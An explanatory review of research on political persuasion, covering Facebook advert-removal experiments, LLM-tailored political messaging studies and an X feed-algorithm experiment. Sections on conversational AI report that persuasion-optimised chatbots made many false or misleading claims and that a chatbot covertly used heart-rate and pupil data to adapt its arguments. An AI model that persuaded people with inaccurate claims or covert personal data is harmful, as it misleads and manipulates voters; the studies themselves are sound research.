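The turnout result excludes effects above 0.69 percentage points, or about 7 voters in 1,000. Allcott and colleagues give the limit as 0.0069 "percentage points", which would be 7 voters in 100,000, but this must be a unit error because they coded turnout as 1 for people who voted and 0 for people who did not. They had also planned the Facebook experiment to detect a change of 1.5 percentage points, so it could not have measured one two hundred times smaller.

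The 0.69 pp limit also covers only one direction. People who saw no political adverts on Facebook were 1.2 pp less likely to report voting, with an interval from about 2.6 pp less likely to 0.2 pp more likely, so the adverts may have raised turnout. Official voting records suggest instead that the adverts lowered turnout by 0.9 pp, but the interval is wide, from a fall of 3.2 pp to a rise of 1.3 pp, partly because NORC could match only about 48% of participants. The two estimates fall on either side of zero, as one would expect if the true effect were small. Even so, neither measure rules out a rise of one percentage point, which could decide a close state.

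### The odd result for Trump

In one result that does not fit the rest, voting support for Trump rose by 0.027 among people who lost only list-targeted adverts, on a scale that counts a Trump vote as +1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0. That is a shift of 2.7 percentage points in the margin between the candidates. Taken alone, it would be statistically significant (p = 0.007).

Allcott and colleagues think this shift arose by chance. It seems to have come from people who would have seen relatively few political adverts anyway, although heavier exposure should produce a larger effect. People's opinions of Trump and their votes in state-level races did not change. Removing all political adverts, including the list-targeted ones, moved the same measure by only 0.005. The study tested nine outcomes in three treatment groups, making 27 tests. If these were independent, at least one would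 give a result this strong about 17% of the time even if the adverts had no effect.

The direction of the result is at least plausible, because about two-thirds of the presidential adverts favoured the Democrats and removing them could have hurt Biden. Reported votes for Biden fell in both Facebook removal groups, by 1.9 percentage points in the list-targeted group and 1.4 in the other. In the group that lost all political adverts, reported votes for Trump also fell, so the combined measure barely changed. But both groups were compared with the same control group, which contained slightly more college graduates and more people who had voted in 2016. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for past voting and many other differences, but an unusual control group could still skew both comparisons in the same direction, so chance remains the better explanation.

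### The price of a vote

Online adverts are cheap, so they may still be worth buying even when a study finds no statistically significant effect. The average Facebook user in the study saw 55 more presidential adverts for their own party than for the other one. At $25.10 per thousand, these cost about $1.39. Allcott and colleagues estimate that this spending gained the party 0.020 net votes per person, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042. Net votes measure the change in the margin, so getting a supporter to the polls counts as one and converting an opponent counts as two.

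Dividing the top of that interval by $1.39 gives 0.030 net votes per dollar, or 30 per $1,000. At that rate, 10,000 net votes would cost about $333,000. This is a minimum, because it uses the most favourable figure in the interval and assumes constant returns. Returns would probably fall as a campaign grew, because it would have to show more adverts to the same people or target people who are harder to sway. The central estimate is 14 net votes per $1,000, or about $714,000 for 10,000. The bottom of the interval is slightly below zero, so the money may have bought no net votes.

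The minimum cost depends on which adverts count as presidential. If only adverts from organisations with financial ties to the campaigns count, the same possible effect is divided by less spending. The upper limit then rises to 77 net votes per $1,000, so 10,000 net votes could cost as little as $130,000.

For television, Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of $170 per vote, or about six votes per $1,000, so 10,000 votes would cost $1.7 million. Their central estimate for Facebook is a lower cost per vote, but the interval is so wide that Facebook adverts could be several times cheaper than television or worthless. They conclude that the overall political impact was "minimal at best". That is fair for the country as a whole, but Biden won Arizona by about 10,500 votes, and the experiment can't rule out a cost per vote that a campaign would willingly pay there.

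The adverts may matter more to campaigns for raising donations than for winning votes. In the official records, they increased contributions by at most about $2.50 per person. At the top of the range, presidential adverts brought in $2,208 for every $1,000 spent, so they could have paid for themselves without changing anyone's vote.

### How far the result carries

Only about one in 195 invited Facebook users completed the first full survey. Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble the platforms' users in party, education, race and activity, but weighting cannot correct for whatever made these people willing to let researchers alter their feeds. They may have been easier or harder to influence than those who ignored the invitation.

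The timing also made a small effect more likely. By late September 2020, most voters had firm opinions of both candidates and had already seen months of campaigning, and the people who lost their Facebook adverts still had television, the news and their friends. The experiment measures what happens when one person stops seeing political adverts while everyone around them keeps seeing them. If an advert changed the news coverage or what people's friends were saying, that change would have reached both groups, so its effect would not show up in a comparison between them.

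The study also provides little evidence about how much personalisation adds to an advert's effect. The results for the list-targeted group show the effect of removing one type of targeted advert, but the study did not compare a targeted advert with the same advert sent to everyone. Choosing an audience from a supporter list is also different from writing a message to suit someone's personality.

Meta had an obvious interest in a finding that its adverts do not sway elections. According to the notes to the working-paper version of *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Meta paid for the research, collected the data with NORC and wrote the code that prepared the platform's records for analysis. Several authors were current or former Meta employees, and some of the academics had received research funding from the company. But the academics reviewed the code, had the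 final say over the analysis plan and the text, and registered the plan the day before the removal began. Meta could not block publication. Voting and donation records from outside the company also show no significant effect. Meta's involvement makes independent tests desirable, but it is not a strong reason to disbelieve this study.

### A longer campaign with two million voters

An independent test from the same election addresses the objection that six weeks was too short. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million campaign against Trump by Acronym, a left-leaning organisation. The campaign ran for eight months in five battleground states and targeted people whom a model rated as persuadable, most of whom paid little attention to politics. Acronym did not show the adverts to a randomly chosen control group. The others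 saw an average of 754 adverts each, and Aggarwal and colleagues checked official records to see who voted.

Average turnout changed by −0.06 pp, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17 pp. This is far more precise than the turnout result from the removal experiment. The average may combine two small opposite effects, because turnout rose by 0.4 pp among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 pp among those who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7 pp gap between the two groups is only just distinguishable from zero. Aggarwal and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They had planned to compare people by party registration, but this was missing for 72% of them. The gap was larger in early voting, at 1.0 pp, but that comparison was also unplanned.

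If the 0.4 pp rise is real, each extra Biden-leaning voter cost around $1,300, because the campaign spent about $5.20 for each person in the treatment group and gained one voter for every 250 people. This estimate ignores any Trump supporters who stayed at home and anyone who changed sides, since neither can be identified from voting records. Still, it suggests that the true cost per net vote was probably far above the $33 minimum implied by the removal experiment. Aggarwal and colleagues also consider it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook adverts in 2016 changed turnout enough to decide that election.

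Even results from two million voters in five states may not hold in a sixth. *Transporting causal effects from a randomized trial without "transportability"* (2024) applies the results to Georgia, which has a larger share of Black voters. Slight unmeasured differences between Georgia and the other states would be enough to make the effect on turnout significant, and its direction could vary by race.

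### Elections that get less attention

Adverts might have a larger effect in elections where voters know little about the candidates. Allcott and colleagues converted the results of several earlier experiments to a common scale, net votes per thousand adverts seen. The intervals below are based on the standard errors they report.

| Election | Net votes per 1,000 adverts seen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
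| US presidential, 2020 (broader definition) | 0.4 | −0.04 to 0.7 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.9 | −0.6 to 2.4 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.2 |
| Berlin state election, 2016 | 0.9 | −0.4 to 2.2 |
| Florida, US House, 2018 | −0.4 | −16 to 15 |
| Mexican municipal elections, 2018 | 23 | −5 to 51 |

Most of the central estimates are somewhat higher than the one for 2020, as the theory predicts, but every interval includes zero. The Mexican figure stands out. Those adverts told people how the governing party in their municipality had performed, so if the effect is real, it may come more from useful information than from clever targeting. *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) reports an experiment in Florida in which people saw the adverts more than 1.1 million times. The estimated effects were very small, but the researchers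 could compare only areas, not individuals, so the converted interval is too wide to be of much use.

Adverts do not reliably prompt people to take even an easy political action. Unan, John and colleagues (2024), in *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration*, found no effect in three field experiments, although people in countries such as Britain can usually register online in under five minutes.

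Campaign groups report better results when they combine adverts with other contact. Movement Labs (2025) tested a mixture of digital adverts, phone calls, letters and postcards in New York City's June 2025 primary and found that it raised turnout by 1.0 pp, but nobody can tell how much of that came from the adverts. When We All Vote, a US turnout group, tried to separate the effect of adverts from that of other contact in 2024. In *Analysis of When We All Vote's 2024 Party At The Polls program*, Ó Cearúil, Hilty and Ghosh (2025) estimate that post, texts, calls and parties near polling places produced an extra voter for every $19 to $23. A separate trial that used Meta adverts in place of post was inconclusive because it covered only 20 postcode areas. The $19 to $23 estimate is also uncertain. At the bottom of the group's confidence interval for the whole programme's effect, each extra voter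 would have cost roughly $270 to $330.

### Adverts that tell people not to vote

The strongest evidence for a large effect concerns voter suppression. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) used a browser tool to record the Facebook adverts that thousands of Americans saw before the 2016 election. They looked for adverts from undisclosed sponsors that urged people to boycott the election, misled them about voting, promoted a third party or attacked the candidate their own side favoured. A Russian operation posted one such advert in the name of an African American group, telling readers not to vote. Non-white voters in battleground counties where minorities form a majority received the most of these adverts.

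Of the people who saw such adverts, 65.9% voted, compared with 67.8% of similar people who did not see them, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. The estimated gap was 17.3 percentage points among the most heavily targeted voters, though estimates for such small groups are imprecise.

This was not a randomised experiment. Advertisers and Facebook's delivery software choose who sees each advert, and they may pick people who were already less likely to vote. Kim and colleagues argue that self-selection cannot explain the gap because people do not choose which adverts they see, but that does not rule out this kind of targeting. They did adjust for 35 characteristics, including past turnout, and found no such gap in a check on the 2012 election. A bigger problem is that people who saw suppression adverts did not differ significantly in turnout from people who saw no political adverts at all. If the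 adverts kept people at home, that comparison should have shown it most clearly. The 17-point gap is also many times larger than any effect in the randomised experiments.

Kim and colleagues are nevertheless right that an average can miss a narrow campaign. If suppression adverts reached one voter in a hundred and cut turnout among them by 5 pp, overall turnout would fall by only 0.05 pp, too little for either of the large 2020 experiments to detect. The removal experiment looked separately at Black and Hispanic users and found no significant difference between the effects on them and on other people, but it removed all political adverts together, most of them ordinary campaign material. It would be hard to justify showing people adverts telling them not to vote as an experiment, but a platform could randomly remove such adverts from the feeds of the people they were aimed at.

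## Political messages tailored to one person by a language model

Campaigns used to choose from adverts that people had already written. A language model can write a new message for every voter, or argue with each of them in a chat window. Many people fear that this will make personal data far more effective for persuasion. Researchers can test this by giving a model facts about some people but not others and comparing how far each group's opinions move.

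The older method already had a modest advantage. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), tested political adverts in advance, used machine learning to estimate which worked best on which kinds of people, and chose each voter's advert accordingly. This beat the other tactics they tried, according to MIT Sloan, but using several facts about a voter to choose the advert worked no better than using one.

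Extra facts about voters may add little to a message's effect. Suppose a campaign has two messages about a tax. Message A moves half the voters by 6 points and the other half by 4, and message B does the reverse. Sending either message to everyone moves opinion by 5 points on average. Sending each voter the more effective message moves it by 6, so perfect knowledge of the voters adds only 1 point. If the campaign picks the right message 70% of the time, the average is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4, a gain of 0.4. More data would improve its choices, but the gain cannot exceed 1 point unless the campaign finds arguments whose effects differ more from voter to voter. A language model might find them, since it can write an argument for one person.

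### One message per person

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts tested with 8,587 people whether tailoring makes political messages more persuasive. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 up to nine facts about a reader, such as age, education and politics, and it wrote a message for that reader on the spot. Other people read either the model's best generic message or one tailored to the wrong facts. The wrongly tailored messages were included because a model might write better when given a particular reader to write for, even an imaginary one. All three kinds of message persuaded people, but on average the correctly tailored ones were no more persuasive than the generic ones.

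In *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (2024), an interview about the experiment, Hackenburg suggests two reasons why tailoring did not help much. Tailoring a text may not be very effective, or GPT-4 may have been bad at it, since even the best models of the time could not reliably reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups. He doubted that more intimate data, such as browsing history, would help much if basic facts did not. But he thought tailoring might well work better in a longer conversation, where a model has more opportunity to use information about the person.

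In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,681 Americans for two experiments, one about immigration and one about controversial topics in schools. Some participants read a generic message from GPT-4. Others read a message it had tailored using their answers to a long list of questions about their religion, income, occupation, home city, party and other characteristics. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which again had their details. With one group it argued its case directly, and with the other it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

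Most of the persuasive effects were between 2.5 and 4 points, with answers converted to a 100-point scale. The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the direct conversation, while motivational interviewing was often the weakest. Argyle and colleagues estimated that the smallest difference they could reliably detect was about 1.5 to 2 points. A large gain from personalisation is therefore unlikely, but they could easily have missed a gain of half a point.

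*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the early experiments, also reports that fitting a model's rhetoric to the reader's party brought no consistent benefit. Studies of messages matched to personality, such as those by Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues, have produced results more favourable to tailoring.

### The debate experiment and its correction

The result that seemed to show a large gain from tailoring came from live debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, matched 900 people with either GPT-4 or another participant. Each pair spent ten minutes debating a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with sides assigned at random. Some opponents, both human and GPT-4, received six facts about the person they faced: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political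 affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between humans. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30% of people agreed more with a human opponent after a debate, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to about 44% of people.

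But this comparison both replaces a human with a machine and adds the personal facts. GPT-4 without the facts had odds 21.9% higher than the humans, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4's odds were 48.7% higher with the facts than without them, and this gap is the gain from personalisation. Salvi and colleagues originally reported the gap as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but in *Author Correction* (2026) they attributed that figure to a calculation error and corrected it to p = 0.07, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. In the example above, GPT-4 without the facts would bring the share of people who agree to about 34%. Adding the facts could change that share by anything from a fall of less than one percentage point to a rise of 20 points.

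The corrected result is therefore compatible with the null results, and also with a very large gain. The design also makes the experiment hard to compare with the others. Each of the four combinations of opponent and information had only 150 debates. No group skipped the debate, so the experiment could compare opponents but not measure how much any of them persuaded people. Participants also had to argue a side themselves, and in every condition except personalised GPT-4 they tended to move towards the side they had been given. Part of personalised GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from avoiding a backlash that someone reading a single message would not feel.

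It is hard to tell from the texts how the personal facts could have helped, because GPT-4's replies with and without them were very similar in length, tone and analytical language. GPT-4 may have used the facts to choose better arguments without changing its style, but the similarity is a further reason for caution.

### A test large enough to find a small gain

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments that could detect much smaller differences. The team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They counted 76,977 participants, but only 42,357 different people took part, some more than once. Participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and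 the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The models received more relevant information than in the earlier studies. In the first experiment, the personalised versions were given how strongly the person initially agreed with the statement and why, in the person's own words. The later experiments added nine more items, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI, and used them in training as well as in the conversation.

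Personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. The gain is real, but about 95% of the combined effect did not depend on personalisation. Estimates for particular models and methods ranged from −0.20 to 0.94. Some were imprecise, with intervals reaching about 2 points, so some methods could produce a somewhat larger gain.

Most other changes to the chatbots made more difference:

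| Change | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Giving the model data about the person | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |
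| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |

The reward model is a form of post-training, or further training after a model has learned from its main body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. With its replies selected this way, a small open model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

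The team's main claim is that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, far more than personalisation did. The 51% comes from that small model, whose effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points. On commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points, hardly more than personal data did. The 3.50-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o is stronger evidence for post-training, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between them, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the training was responsible.

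Even a "generic" chatbot, which has no profile of the person, reads what they type and can answer their objections as they come up. The 0.43 points therefore measure the added effect of knowing about the person in advance. Some of the 3.60 points gained from conversation may also come from tailoring, although conversations also contain more material than a 200-word message. Argyle and colleagues found no such benefit from conversation, perhaps because they tested only two issues with far fewer people.

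A month after people talked with GPT-4o, the researchers contacted them again and found that between 36% and 42% of the original change remained.

### More claims, less accuracy

The number of checkable claims moved people most. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Moral reframing did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

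Many of the extra claims were wrong. The researchers checked 466,769 claims using a version of GPT-4o with web search, and two professional fact-checkers largely agreed with its judgements on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

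Making false claims does not appear to make a model more persuasive. In one test, researchers told a model to make up information, and it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is that models run short of solid evidence when producing as many claims as possible. The trade-off was not universal, since training open models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

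To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations in which the combination of model, prompt, training and personal data should have worked best. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They averaged 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30%, or about seven per conversation, were false or misleading. Few people could check that many during the conversation.

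This danger differs from the one Cambridge Analytica made famous because it does not require a secret file on the voter. It can still be manipulation on Noggle's account if the campaign knows its claims are unreliable and wants people to believe them anyway. If the campaign neither knows nor cares whether they are reliable, Klenk's definition fits better.

### Chatbots against campaign adverts

A conversation may persuade people more than a written message does, but less than a professional advert. Earlier evidence suggested that language models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations between them. Only one of its twelve comparisons, the personalised debates with GPT-4, involved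 a model that had been given personal data.

Newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, in August 2025, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Conversations with chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. Chatbots also raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert from an earlier study. These figures are shares of people who took a side, so they are not directly comparable with the smaller movements on a 100-point scale.

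Claude models were the most persuasive across the two experiments, and Grok the least. The instruction to use information, copied from the large British test, made no clear difference overall, but it lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. The most effective technique therefore depends on the model, and the ranking in the table above may not hold for newer models.

The chatbots also had advantages that a campaign could not count on. Participants were paid to take part, and the chatbots typically produced over 600 words in seven turns, while the video ended within a minute. An advert can reach someone who is looking at photos of friends, but a chatbot needs that person to join a discussion about a topic such as the minimum wage. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this need for active participation perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside surveys. Margetts made a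 similar point about the 2024 experiment, saying that people online generally prefer shopping to politics.

### Noticing, and being warned

In the debate experiment, about three in four participants who faced GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI. Those who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who thought it was human. This may be because people find it easier to concede to a machine, or because strong arguments made them suspect one. Recognising a chatbot did not reliably make people resist its arguments. Salvi and colleagues did not ask whether participants had noticed the use of their personal details, which is harder to spot.

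In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella and colleagues tested whether a warning could make microtargeted adverts less persuasive. Their three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 people, used real political adverts from Facebook, with the images and advertisers' names removed. Each participant scored high or low on openness and saw ten adverts that suited their personality and five that did not. A pop-up covered five of the matched adverts until the participant closed it. In the later studies, participants read in the pop-up that the advert seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you", probably because of microtargeting.

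The pop-up did not make the matched adverts less persuasive, even though each study had enough participants to give it at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% drop. However, everyone in the later studies first read an explanation of microtargeting and knew that only some of the targeted adverts would carry a warning. That may have made them wary of all the adverts, which would hide some of the pop-up's benefit. The researchers measured how people rated each advert, not whether anyone changed their mind.

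The failure is also understandable, because a warning about style gives readers no reason to think that an advert is false or leaves something out. They can accept the warning and still reasonably like the argument. A notice that identified a misleading claim, or showed what other voters had been promised, would give people information they could act on, but these studies did not test one.

Personal data can also come from the body. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and hold four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participants had chosen. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, either secretly or openly, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. The participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

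While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all the conversations, people moved towards its position in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After the researchers revealed the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank from 1.42 to 0.33 points, but there was no clear sign that the chatbot moved opinions less. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but could not tell how.

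These are large differences for such a small study, and their cause is uncertain. Switching off the sensing also removed the instructions to read the person's mood and adapt. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might be more persuasive to anyone. A better comparison would keep the instructions but give the chatbot someone else's heartbeat data, much as Hackenburg and Margetts tailored some messages to the wrong facts. The disclosure always came halfway through, so Wei and colleagues cannot separate its effect from that of tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot.

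### What a long history might add

Most of these experiments gave a model a short profile and one chance to use it. An AI assistant that someone has used for a year may know their debts, their quarrels, whom they trust and which arguments have changed their mind before. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain information might matter more than the demographic facts they used, and that repeated contact might have larger effects than a few minutes of reading.

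There is reason to doubt that more personal data would make tailored messages much more persuasive. The large British test gave models each person's own reasons for holding an opinion, which should be among the most useful things for a persuader to know, but tailoring still increased persuasion by less than half a point. If most people respond to roughly the same evidence, a more detailed profile would add little.

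But an assistant that talks with someone for a year could do more than choose arguments to suit them. The person may come to trust it because it has given them good advice on other matters, and it can wait until they are worried or undecided. It can also try one approach, see how they react and try another the next week. The reward model in the British test learned from other people's conversations and never had a second attempt at the same person on the same issue.

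To measure whether an assistant's memory of a person makes its political messages more persuasive, researchers would need volunteers who already use an assistant with a long memory. They could let it draw on that memory when discussing politics with a random half of the volunteers. The other half would need to talk to the same assistant with the memory switched off, so that researchers could separate the effect of what the assistant knows from the effect of how much people trust it. They could then compare the two groups' opinions weeks later.

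## Switching X's feed algorithm on and off

Unlike a chatbot, a feed can influence people without making an argument, just by changing which posts they read. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which 4,965 Americans used either a chronological feed or one ranked by the algorithm of X, formerly Twitter, for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues, but people who switched the other way did not become more liberal.

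### Two feeds and four groups

In 2023 X users could choose between two tabs. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. "For you", the default, reordered those posts, hid some of them and added others from accounts the user did not follow. Without help from X, the researchers recruited active users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs, and paid $2.50 to those who stayed on it and completed a second survey. Before the experiment, 76% of the participants were using "For you".

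About half of the people on each tab therefore had to change, which created four groups. These were their results at the end:

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thinks the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
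| Has no positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 pp more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime (interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were 5.5 pp more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2), and 7.4 pp less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 SD in the conservative direction.

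Party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change. Affective polarisation is hostility towards the other party, usually measured by how much more warmly people feel about their own. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political attitudes, even though that comparison had about 3,800 participants and the comparison for switching it on had only about 1,200.

The last three columns of the table are very similar. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along, and people who had switched it off still gave those answers. Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. This is what we would expect if the algorithm changes opinions fairly quickly and the change then lasts.

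### How an effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Someone who sees an activist's post under "For you" may follow the account. If they later return to "Following", they will still see the activist's posts.

The researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts rose much less, from 32.0% to 33.0%, but still outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one in the algorithmic feed. The algorithm made a larger difference to which kinds of account appeared. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

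People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow a larger number of conservative activists, but not of liberal ones. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was later 9.0 pp higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched (interval 2.6 to 15.5). No such difference had existed before the experiment, so the algorithm had changed their chronological feeds too.

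The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinion. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so the 3.7 pp difference in following a conservative account amounts to about ten people. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect persists by looking at people who had chosen the algorithmic feed long before. A more direct test would be to return the newly switched group to the chronological feed for a few months and see whether their opinions drifted back.

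### Testing the result

The key comparison is between groups of 626 and 580 people, so the estimates are rough. The researchers asked about the investigations, Ukraine and policy priorities only in the second survey, so they could not check directly whether the groups already differed on these subjects. The group that stayed on the chronological feed may by chance have been slightly more liberal from the start.

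However, chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. The estimates barely changed when the researchers adjusted for party, age, education and other characteristics. If the algorithm had no effect, a shift as large as the one in the combined index would occur only about four times in 1,000. The contrast between switching on and switching off is also unlikely to be due to chance. On the combined index, the results depart from equal and opposite effects by roughly three times the margin typically expected from chance. This comparison is needed because two similar effects can fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance, so finding that only one is significant doesn't show that they differ.

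A more serious problem is that people had chosen their own starting feed. Comparisons between people who started on the same feed remain unbiased, because chance decided which of them switched. But the initial choice offers another possible explanation for why switching the algorithm off had no effect. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and more of them used X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after reweighting the two groups to resemble each other, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it. The shifts of 5 to 7 percentage points should therefore not be generalised to everyone on X, since the experiment measured them among the quarter of active users who had avoided the algorithm.

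The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Yet the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%). If only the balance of posts mattered, Democrats' views should have shifted more. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and independents were more willing to accept conservative messages, which is plausible, but the sample was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

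The experiment took place about a year before Elon Musk, X's owner, endorsed Trump. X can change its ranking at any time without telling anyone. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), says the results could be different today. The 2023 figures are therefore good evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but weak evidence about how far, or even in which direction, X's current feed shifts them.

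### Why Meta's experiment found nothing

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known earlier test of whether feed algorithms affect political attitudes. The researchers worked with Meta during the 2020 US election, in the same project that removed political adverts from some users' feeds. They replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The chronological feed changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or key attitudes.

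The Meta and X results conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they took people off a ranked feed on Meta's platforms, and Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they did this on X. Only the X experiment also switched the algorithm on for people who had been using the feed without it. If ranking has a lasting effect, the Meta experiment began too late to detect it, because its participants had already been using a ranked feed.

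In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out a different problem with the Meta study. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, which staff called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. These changes altered the ranked feed, which was supposed to stay fixed as the standard of comparison. Guess and colleagues had reported that this feed contained 40.9% less material from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on the ranked feed fell by about 24% around that time. The emergency changes may therefore have made the ranked feed compare better with the chronological one than it usually would.

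*Science*, which published the study, later warned in an editorial that the measures may have affected the study's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Another critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the original papers from Meta's collaborations with academics explicitly mentioned the changes.

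The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation much more than the finding about attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure anyone's opinions, and they admit that their figures use a different definition of an untrustworthy source and cover slightly different dates. They date the change to the period starting on 3 November, almost six weeks after the experiment began. Losing Facebook's normal ranking might have changed people's views more than losing the emergency version did. But switching off X's ranking in 2023, long after the election emergency, had no effect on attitudes either, so the emergency measures are probably not the main reason the Facebook experiment found no effect on attitudes.

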